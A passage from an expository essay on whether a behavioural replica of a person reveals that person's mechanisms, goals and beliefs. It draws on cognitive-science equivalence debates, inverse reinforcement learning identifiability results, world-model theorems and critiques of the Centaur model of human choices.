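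The customer's future orders depend only on whether the number of past visits is even or odd, so the smallest machine that reproduces them is the switch. In the counter, states 0 and 2 correspond to the switch's "tea next" state, and states 1 and 3 to its "coffee next" state. In any other machine that orders like this customer, every state the machine enters also corresponds to one of these two. So even complete knowledge of the customer's behaviour would identify only the smallest machine, and the real customer could contain any amount of further structure.

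### What finite tests leave open

Nobody has complete knowledge of a person's behaviour. Suppose a test consists of ten messages, each of them either friendly or hostile. The subject replies politely to everything, except that one particular sequence of ten messages would make them resign. The replica never resigns. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences and only one exposes the difference, so the chance of finding it with $N$ random tests is

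$$1 - \left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^N$$

The chance of finding the sequence is 9% with 100 random tests and 62% with 1,000. If the sequence were 20 messages long, a single random test would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

A tester who suspects that ten hostile messages in a row would trigger different behaviour can just send them. Choosing tests using a theory about the subject is much more efficient than choosing them at random, but it doesn't help with a trigger that nobody has thought of. Testing people also poses a practical obstacle that testing machines doesn't. The calculation assumes that every test starts from the same state, but receiving ten hostile messages changes a person's state.

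### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists met the same problem when they began writing computer programs as models of thought. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the terms many of them now use, weak and strong equivalence. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same outputs from the same inputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also follow the same step-by-step procedure and build it from the same basic operations.

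For example, one person might work out 25 × 12 by adding 250 and 50, while another notices that it equals 100 × 3. If both always get such problems right, they are weakly but not strongly equivalent on those problems. The switch and the counter are also weakly but not strongly equivalent.

Richardson and colleagues say the Turing test checks only for weak equivalence. They also class Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to people. They think it would be pointless to hold AI to Pylyshyn's stricter standard, which they call "hard" equivalence, because a brain and a language model are so different. They use "strong" equivalence for a looser likeness between processes, such as whether both systems revise their work after failure. They may be right about what to demand of AI, but someone who hopes to learn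 from a replica how its subject thinks needs more than weak equivalence.

### Pictures or descriptions

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how the mind represents an object that a person imagines. Some thought the representation was rather like a picture, and others thought it was a list of abstract statements about the object's parts. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour couldn't show which side was right, because a difference in the representation can be offset by a difference in the process that uses it.

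His proof splits a model into three steps. An encoding $E$ turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a transformation $T$ changes that representation, and a decoding $D$ turns the result into a response. Now take a rival kind of representation and a function $f$ that translates each old representation into a new one, without ever giving two of them the same translation. Define the rival model's steps as

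$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. Each translation then cancels with the next one:

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(f^{-1}(f(T(f^{-1}(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S)))$$

The rival responds to every stimulus as the original does. It also goes through the same number of steps, so it will predict the same response times if each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the original. This requires the rival to translate quickly enough, which Anderson assumes it can do because too little is known about the brain to rule it out.

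The proof makes the rival model look contrived, because it seems to translate back and forth constantly. Anderson therefore works through a real experiment in which people see a tilted letter and say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of dots and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. In the rival model, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and its angle as a number, and changes that number in small steps. If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps in both models, and the rival model never has to translate its list back into dots.

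Neither a list of numbers nor a grid of dots gives a reason for small steps, because a program could subtract 60 degrees or rotate the grid by 60 degrees all at once. The gradual change is an extra assumption in both models.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it, partly because he wrongly assumed that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. This objection seems right for some theories. Suppose a theory says that people store only the description "the letter R, leaning right". The description has lost the exact angle, and no function can recover it. The theory would therefore predict different behaviour from one in which people store a picture, and an experiment could reject it. Anderson's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the rival theory to preserve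 every distinction that the original makes. So behaviour can be used to test which information people keep, even if it can't show the format in which they keep it.

Hayes-Roth also denied that a theory of abstract statements deserves equal credit just because it can be adjusted to fit results that favour images. In general, a theory that predicted a result deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. Anderson replied that imagery theorists had often only felt that their theory implied the result, and that any real prediction came from the representation and the process together.

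Anderson also mentions, with some sympathy, the view that the difference between two models is almost meaningless if they match step for step. That view doesn't fully resolve underdetermination, because the switch and the counter don't match state for state, and the difference between having two states and having four is real.

### One at a time or all at once

Serial and parallel search seem easy to tell apart by timing, unlike pictures and descriptions. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Their response time rose linearly, by about 40 milliseconds per memorised digit. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with those in memory one at a time.

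*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) describes how researchers, including Townsend, later found that a parallel search can produce the same straight line if its comparisons share a limited capacity. Suppose a comparison using the whole capacity takes 40 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has been running. When $k$ comparisons run at once, each gets $1/k$ of the capacity and is $1/k$ as likely to finish in the next millisecond. But there are $k$ of them, so the average wait until one finishes is still 40 milliseconds. The remaining comparisons then share the freed capacity, so all $n$ comparisons take $40n$ milliseconds on average.

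The table shows the average search time in milliseconds under three models.

| Digits in memory | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 83 |
| 6 | 240 | 240 | 98 |

With these assumptions, the first two models predict the same full spread of search times as well as the same averages. Sternberg's data ruled out the model in the last column, in which search time rises more and more slowly, but not parallel search in general. Townsend complains that, more than twenty years later, psychologists were still mistakenly treating a straight line as proof of serial search.

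### Does simplicity help?

One reply is to prefer the simplest mechanism that fits the behaviour, which for the café customer is the switch. The switch is all we need to predict the next order, but it's weaker as a claim about how the customer decides. A customer who collects stamps on a loyalty card may well be counting to four anyway, and brains may keep distinctions they don't need.

It's also often unclear which account is simpler. Many researchers defended serial search as simpler, but Townsend points out that with enough practice, response times can become almost flat. A parallel theory can explain this as an increase in capacity, whereas a serial theory has to assume that the mind switches to another kind of search. In the imagery debate, Anderson thought that simplicity favoured a single abstract code for everything, while efficiency favoured separate codes for spatial, verbal and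 abstract information. He found the efficiency argument compelling.

Simplicity gives us even less reason to trust that the parts of a replica match those of the person. A language model trained on the writing of many people is far larger than it needs to be to imitate one of them, so if we preferred simple mechanisms, we would have to reject the replica itself as an account of that person.

### Limits on memory and speed

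People have limited memories and respond within limited times, which excludes some mechanisms. For example, a person can't work like Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, because no brain could store the table. Similarly, if someone can tell within a second whether a string of letters is one of 30,000 words they know, they aren't checking the words one at a time at 40 milliseconds each, because checking them all would take 20 minutes. However, a search that halved the list at every step would need only 15 steps, or 0.6 seconds, and a parallel search could also be fast enough, so very different mechanisms remain possible.

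A limit on memory also makes complete testing possible in principle. If two machines with $m$ and $n$ states behave differently at all, they will do so on some sequence of at most $m + n - 1$ inputs. For two machines with 12 states each and two possible inputs at each step, that means about 8 million sequences of 23 inputs, which a computer could run through. But a man who remembers whether each of 20 colleagues owes him a favour must have at least $2^{20}$ possible states, or about a million, so the guarantee would require sequences of around two million inputs.

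These limits also apply to the subject and not to the replica. The replica runs on a computer with different memory and speed, so it might be able to use a mechanism that no brain could.

### Richer data

A better response is to collect data for which the rival mechanisms predict different results. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with serial and parallel search, and their results show what it can achieve and how much work it takes.

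One method is to show people several items, all of them targets. In a serial search, the number of targets shouldn't matter, because the first item checked is always a target. If comparisons run at once and at full speed, the first one tends to finish sooner when there are more targets. With the figures above, the average time to the first result would fall from 40 milliseconds for one target to 20 for two. But the model with a fixed shared capacity still predicts 40, because two comparisons at half speed take as long on average to produce a first result as one at full speed.

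With this method, better performance with an extra target is therefore more conclusive than worse performance. White (2026) found that an extra target helped people in a colour task, which rules out the standard serial model. In a word-meaning task, an extra target made performance worse, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity. Thornton and Gilden applied a multiple-target method to 29 search studies and concluded that most of the searches were parallel with limited capacity.

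Another method is to slow down particular comparisons. Suppose that blurring either of two items adds 30 milliseconds to its comparison, and that the person must finish both comparisons. In a serial search, blurring both items adds 60 milliseconds. If the comparisons run at the same time, the delays overlap, and blurring both may add only about 30. Townsend reports a proof that the delays overlap this way in every parallel search whose comparisons are independent of each other. In the table's shared-capacity model, the comparisons aren't independent, because each speeds up when the other finishes. The total work is the same as in a serial search, so this model also predicts an average delay of 60 milliseconds.

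Interrupting the search can help detect this model. If people process items one at a time, an interruption should leave at most one item partly processed, whereas if they process items together, it may leave several, and people should confuse more of them with similar-looking ones. But Townsend notes that this test can't distinguish a parallel search from one that keeps switching between items before finishing any.

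Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart only by combining several experiments, each with its own assumptions. The blurring test, for example, is valid only if blurring an item affects just the comparison involving that item. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) call serial and parallel systems "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment, although they also list methods that succeed. A finding from one task may also not hold for another, since people seem to search simple patterns in parallel and more complex ones serially.

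Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend a similar approach to testing language models as models of human thought. They point out that a model can fit people's answers well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that an experiment was designed to make. They want tests that include those comparisons and cover many related tasks and groups of people. A mechanism that only superficially resembles people's is less likely to pass all of them.

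Most replicas are learned from messages or survey answers, usually without response times, and how quickly a replica answers depends on the computer it runs on. More data of the same kind will make the replica more accurate, but it won't distinguish between two mechanisms that would produce the same data. Brain measurements could distinguish them, and Anderson expected the question of imagery to stay open without such measurements.

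### What behaviour does establish

Behaviour can refute a mechanism even where it can't confirm one. As Anderson points out, an experiment that disproves a model also disproves every model equivalent to it. If the café customer orders tea twice in a row, that rules out the switch, the counter and every larger counter.

Behaviour can also show which distinctions a subject must keep track of. The customer who alternates reliably must have some way of telling even visits from odd ones. Similarly, someone who responds with probabilities must keep track of any difference in the past that changes the chances of what they do later. How much we learn about the mechanism from this depends on how much detail we want. If "keeps track of whether the last order was tea" is detailed enough, the switch and the counter have the same mechanism.

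An accurate replica could help find such distinctions, because a builder can restart it and change one event in its history, which is impossible with a person. Suppose a manager hears on Monday that a colleague may be leaving, and on Thursday gives an important project to somebody else. A builder could run the manager's replica through the same week with and without Monday's news. If the replica gives the colleague the project only when the news is missing, and the manager would do the same, the news must have left a trace that lasted until Thursday. The trace could be a belief that the colleague is leaving, a vague unease about relying on them, or even a note in the manager's diary, with nothing left in his memory.

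## Whether a person's goals and beliefs can be read from a replica

People usually explain someone's actions by what that person wants and believes. For example, they might say that a manager reassigned a colleague's project because he wanted it finished and believed the colleague was leaving. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to make this kind of inference systematic, at least for goals.

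In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for a policy that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the task of finding a reward function that would explain a given policy.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work and a parallel literature in economics. They explain that a reward function can help predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has recorded. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain little about how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used those estimates to calculate what they would buy if the tax were lower.

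A replica could make it easier to infer a person's goals and beliefs, because it can answer thousands of questions that the person wouldn't have the patience for. If the replica were perfect, so that its policy was exactly the person's, could we work out what the person wants?

### Different rewards, same policy

To get from choices to goals, we need a rule that connects them. A common one gives each action a probability of

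$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \times u(a))$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's utility, meaning how much the person values it and what follows from it, and $\beta$ is how consistently the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best.

The person who accepts 75% of lunch invitations says yes three times as often as no, so $\beta$ times the difference in utility must be $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The difference could be 1.1 with $\beta = 1$, or 2.2 with $\beta = 0.5$. Doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ leaves the probability of every choice the same, so we can't tell from behaviour whether someone has a mild preference that they follow consistently or a strong one that they follow erratically.

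This ambiguity is fairly harmless because it leaves the order of preferences and the trade-offs unchanged. If a $10 charge halves the value of lunch, the lunch is worth $20 to this person on either scale.

How much a person's behaviour reveals about their preferences depends on how we assume they choose their actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that in the long run they do about as well as they could have. In general, their behaviour then reveals their favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others.

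A more troublesome ambiguity arises when actions have consequences. Suppose a man walks to a shop every evening and buys cigarettes. Here are two possible reward functions for him:

| | Wants the cigarettes | Enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walking to the shop | −2 | 3 |
| Buying cigarettes there | 5 | 0 |
| Leaving the shop without any | 0 | −5 |
| Total for walking and buying | 3 | 3 |
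| Total for walking and not buying | −2 | −2 |

In the second account, he goes out for the walk and buys cigarettes only because he'd hate to leave empty-handed. The totals are identical, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ if roadworks turn the walk into a loop that leads back home, because he would then stay in if he wanted cigarettes but still go if he enjoyed the walk.

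The table is an instance of a general recipe. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each situation $s$, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step compared with this one. Whatever the person gains on entering a situation, they lose again on acting in it, so the policy doesn't change. In the table, $h$ is 5 for the shop and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however much data there is. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. That fits the behaviour perfectly, but only by assuming that the man likes doing whatever he does.

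Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it matters which candidate reward function we pick. If the choice rule is correct and we use the reward function only in the environment where we learned it, all the candidates rank every possible policy in the same order. If the consequences of actions change even slightly, the candidates may rank policies differently.

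The remedy is to observe the person in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. We could describe a second environment to a replica, such as one with roadworks, and see what it does, but replicas are least dependable in situations that are missing from the person's record.

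### A goal, its opposite, or no goal

So far we have assumed that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

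Any policy $\pi$ then fits at least three very different people:

- A rational person with a goal. The reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- An anti-rational person with the opposite goal. The reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
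- A person with no goal and a fixed habit. The reward is always 0, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help here, since $\pi$ can already include what they would do in all of them. If the man stays at home during the roadworks, the anti-rational account is that he chose the option he valued least.

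An obvious response is that the anti-rational account is contrived, and that we should prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, written $K$. Applying the planner to the reward function produces $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The three pairs above, meanwhile, need only a few lines of code in addition to $\pi$. Therefore

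$$K(\text{any of the three}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_2$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small in any reasonable programming language. All three are thus about as simple as an explanation can be.

An explanation that we'd find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify which part of the behaviour is a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about that, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements.

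This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. But their conclusion about opposite goals doesn't depend on it. We can take whatever account of a person seems most sensible, reverse the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about two minus signs longer. That difference in length is too small to give us much confidence that the person wants something rather than its opposite.

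### The smoker

The problem also arises without anti-rational people. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose he lights up every evening and tells his friends that he wants to stop. At least three accounts fit:

| What he wants | Why he smokes | Why he says he wants to stop |
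|---|---|---|
| To smoke | He values it more than his health | It's what people expect a smoker to say |
| To stop | The craving defeats him each evening | It's true |
| Neither | Habit | Habit |

If a person smokes every evening but says they want to stop, a perfect replica will do both too. It reproduces both pieces of evidence about the person's goals but doesn't show how to weigh them. Adding ten more years of the same behaviour and conversations to the record would only provide more evidence of both kinds.

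The second account needn't involve anything mysterious. It could result from how people weigh the future. Studies of human behaviour suggest that people discount a reward $t$ steps away by something like $1/(1+t)$, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym membership, but their numbers for exercise also suit a smoker. Say that an evening without cigarettes costs him 16 and brings a benefit of 30 the day after. The value he puts on abstaining tomorrow, and then on abstaining tonight, is

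$$-\frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 2, \qquad -16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

Every evening, a smoker prefers to smoke now and stop tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes he prefers to smoke again. Exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, cannot produce this reversal.

Skalse and Abate show that inconsistent discounting makes a person's underlying rewards especially hard to use. Even with unlimited observation and a correct model of how the person discounts, the reward functions that fit their behaviour generally disagree about what would be best for someone who discounted consistently. In the smoker's case, what would be best by that standard may be what we hoped to learn.

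### Assumptions, incentives and reflection

One approach is to make explicit assumptions about how people go wrong. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many combinations of preferences, false beliefs and discounting, and calculates how probable each is given a person's choices. They tested it on simulated people walking to a restaurant. In one case, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, a woman takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The detour suggests that she expects to be tempted, since it would otherwise make little sense.

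When someone ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three, the program gave a 59% probability, not much better than even, that they preferred the café. A program that did not allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Human judges also favoured temptation as the explanation for both routes, but they had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café.

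Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people agree about such cases because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as a mistake. Inferences that rely on these assumptions can still be good, but only if the assumptions themselves are good.

In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate show that a method based on the exponential choice rule still ranks policies correctly if it uses the wrong $\beta$, but not if the rule is wrong in any other way. Finding only the best policy is less demanding, and roughly requires that people choose the best action more often than any other. If stopping is best for the smoker, he doesn't meet even this requirement, because he smokes every evening.

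Researchers can also learn how people err from tasks where the goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. This replaces some guesswork with evidence, but we have to assume that people err in similar ways where their goals aren't obvious, and someone's driving mistakes probably reveal little about their cravings.

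Another approach is to vary the incentives, for example by offering the smoker a contract under which he hands over $200 and gets it back only if he doesn't smoke for a month. A man who simply values smoking has no reason to sign, so signing would be strong evidence, on any ordinary view of human motives, that he wants to stop and expects to fail without help. A refusal is less informative, because he may want to stop and wrongly believe that he can do it alone. The offer has to go to the man himself, rather than his replica, unless his record contains similar offers. Without them, the replica's answer is mostly a guess about smokers in general.

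We could also ask the smoker whether, on reflection, he would take a pill that removed the craving. If he says yes, most people would conclude that he really wants to stop. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A perfect replica would reproduce his reflections, including their instability. Giving his reflections more weight than his smoking seems reasonable, but that is a decision about which behaviour should count, and observing more of his behaviour cannot settle it.

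### Reading beliefs from choices

Beliefs are easier to infer when we know what the person wants. Suppose a doctor who cares only about recovery chooses between surgery and a drug. If we vary the drug's recovery rate and the doctor switches to the drug once the rate passes 70%, the doctor must believe that surgery works about 70% of the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a similar choice between two treatments to introduce the general method. Rawat and Rust describe a real case in which researchers inferred how professional tennis players believe the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win.

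If we don't know a person's goal, the same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose a doctor switches from surgery to another treatment once that treatment's chance of recovery reaches 70%. If the doctor cares only about recovery, this implies a belief that surgery also offers a 70% chance. But if the doctor dislikes putting patients through surgery and would give up 10 percentage points of recovery to avoid it, the same switch implies a belief that surgery offers an 80% chance.

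Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his hand, but only if we assume that she then acts on her goal. It would also help to know how she reached her decision, since she would have relied on the cards in the first case and on Bob's confidence in the second.

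People may also misperceive what happens to them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly between options that sometimes pay off, such as two slot machines. If the machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time, but the player fails to notice half of the wins, the player will choose exactly like an unbiased person whose machines pay out 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees the choices but not the payouts can never tell the two players apart.

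Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can reveal some biases. If the observer makes one machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player gives up on it. A player with a strong confirmation bias, who dismisses losses on a machine they already trust, keeps playing it. But the player who overlooks wins still notices every loss, so they give up as an unbiased player does.

### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

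*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent contains an approximate model of its whole environment. The agent in the proof takes a goal as an additional input, so an experimenter can give it any goal and see what it does.

The proof uses a switching point, as with the doctor. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. The experimenter tells the agent to achieve either of two things in 100 presses: at most $k$ flashes, or more than $k$. The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action, and a capable agent commits to the likelier one. The value of $k$ at which it switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of how often the button works. Doing this for every action in every situation gives a complete model. For an outcome with a true probability of $P$, the error is at most

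$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its shortfall, so that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is 0.3 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.20 for goals of 11 steps and 0.065 for goals of 101 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit for 101 steps rises to 0.09. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needn't know any of the probabilities, and its policy reveals nothing about them.

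The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent must also see the whole situation and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last two conditions, with exceptions. For example, if every situation looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the probabilities.

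Replicas of people don't meet these conditions. People can't always return to an earlier situation, and they are bad at many of the goals an experimenter might set. The bigger problem is that a record mostly shows the subject pursuing their own goals. Even in chess, which has fixed rules and a visible board, a replica of a player is trained only on games that player was trying to win, so it offers little evidence of how they would pursue any other goal.

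Richens and colleagues recover the real environment, which a competent agent must have got roughly right, rather than the agent's beliefs about it. They note that the same procedure would recover those beliefs if we assumed that the agent acted almost optimally according to them. For people, this is the assumption that the smoker example calls into question. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that, without a check against the real environment, the recovered model may only rationalise the behaviour.

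A replica that runs on a language model can be given any goal, but it may pursue that goal using knowledge its subject never had, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Richens and colleagues' procedure might therefore recover what the language model has learned about the world instead of what the subject believes. Paying the subject for correct predictions would reveal their beliefs more directly, because we'd have a good idea of what they wanted.

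## When a model of behaviour does show how the person works

The café switch and the counter prove that an imitation can work differently from the original, but not that it usually does. A single model that has to match people's choices in hundreds of different tasks is much more constrained than a model of one customer's orders, and the simplest way to match them all might be to compute roughly what people compute. If so, we could learn something about how people work from a good enough imitation of their varied behaviour.

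Researchers can test whether a model of behaviour shows how a person works by comparing it with evidence it was not trained on, such as response times, brain recordings, or what happens when part of the system stops working. The best-known attempt used Centaur, a model of people in general rather than of one person.

### Centaur's predictions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text. Each participant's session became one long document containing the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. The dataset, Psych-101, has 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices.

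They tested Centaur on participants they had kept out of the training data, and on experiments unlike those in Psych-101. The table shows the average loss per choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
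| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%, to the choice the participant made. The specialised models' loss of 0.56 corresponds to 57%. Centaur did better than these models in all but one of the experiments compared.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant, whereas here one set of parameters was used for everyone. The logical reasoning result is also weaker than it looks. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five options, and guessing evenly among five gives a loss of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If these questions also had five options, Centaur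 did better than Llama but no better than guessing.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them for a whole session. Suppose two slot machines pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and swap after 50 rounds. A model that always repeats the participant's last choice, much like a driving network that copies the driver's last action, will predict most rounds correctly but never switch when it plays by itself. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game, some runs stayed with the first machine after the swap, even though Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice. (They compared both with a simulated learner, not with people.)

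Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a game designed to reveal that people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. They found no such difference in Centaur's choices. Binz and colleagues had used the same game as evidence for Centaur, because the model earned about as much as people did (54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8) and seemed to explore to a similar degree. The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of their disagreement.

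### Did Centaur find a shortcut?

If Centaur predicts choices from superficial patterns, such as a habit of alternating between two keys, we can learn little from its success about how people do the tasks. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after finding that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the prompt contained little more than past choices.

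Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for four tasks. Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When the prompts contained only the past choices, it did better on two. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur didn't follow it and again did better than the specialised models on all four. They concluded that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, although it did best with the original prompts.

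The test with the letter J is less damaging than it sounds. Centaur was trained to predict what the participant would do, and the transcript still showed the participant often pressing other keys, so a reader could reasonably conclude that this person was ignoring the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that in every experiment, Centaur is continuing a story about somebody else. That would explain why it didn't follow the order. It would also mean that Centaur never does the participant's task and only predicts what someone doing it would do.

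Binz and colleagues didn't respond when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* asked them about Liu and Ding's results. The most thorough answer so far comes from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

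$$R = \frac{\log k - L_{\text{altered}}}{\log k - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $L$ is the loss.

| What the prompt contained | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The same sentences, with details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Past choices and a list of the options | −26% |

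Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing what participants saw and the feedback they got eliminated the models' advantage. The negative values mean the models did worse than guessing, probably because such prompts were unlike anything in their training. A model trained on past choices alone might therefore do better. Still, these models clearly relied on the content of the experiment.

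Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the order of the rounds carries no information, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in another experiment, where each offer depended on the previous answer. This is good evidence against a crude shortcut, but it comes from only one experiment of each kind and from smaller models than Centaur. It also doesn't show that the models process the information as people do.

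### Response times and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also offered evidence from response times. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are more uncertain which option to choose. A common measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the choice probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which for two options is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. Regressions that used Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 75% for regressions that used Llama's entropies and 77% for those that used the specialised models' entropies.

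Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that the entropy adds no information beyond the choice probabilities. If Hick's law holds, any model with the right probabilities will predict response times well, however it arrived at them. This seems right. The result is a useful check on Centaur's probabilities, but it doesn't involve the time or steps Centaur takes. The 87% also overstates Centaur's contribution, because it includes differences that the regression estimates directly from the response times, such as some people being slower than others.

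The same problem affects any attempt to link a model's output to human processing, which requires what Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis. For example, many researchers assume that a word takes longer to read if a language model gives it a low probability. But larger models, which are better at predicting words, don't necessarily predict reading times better. Others have proposed measuring effort by the length of the reasoning a model writes before answering. Shah and colleagues warn that this text may misrepresent what produced the answer, so a match between its length and human effort could be a coincidence of writing style.

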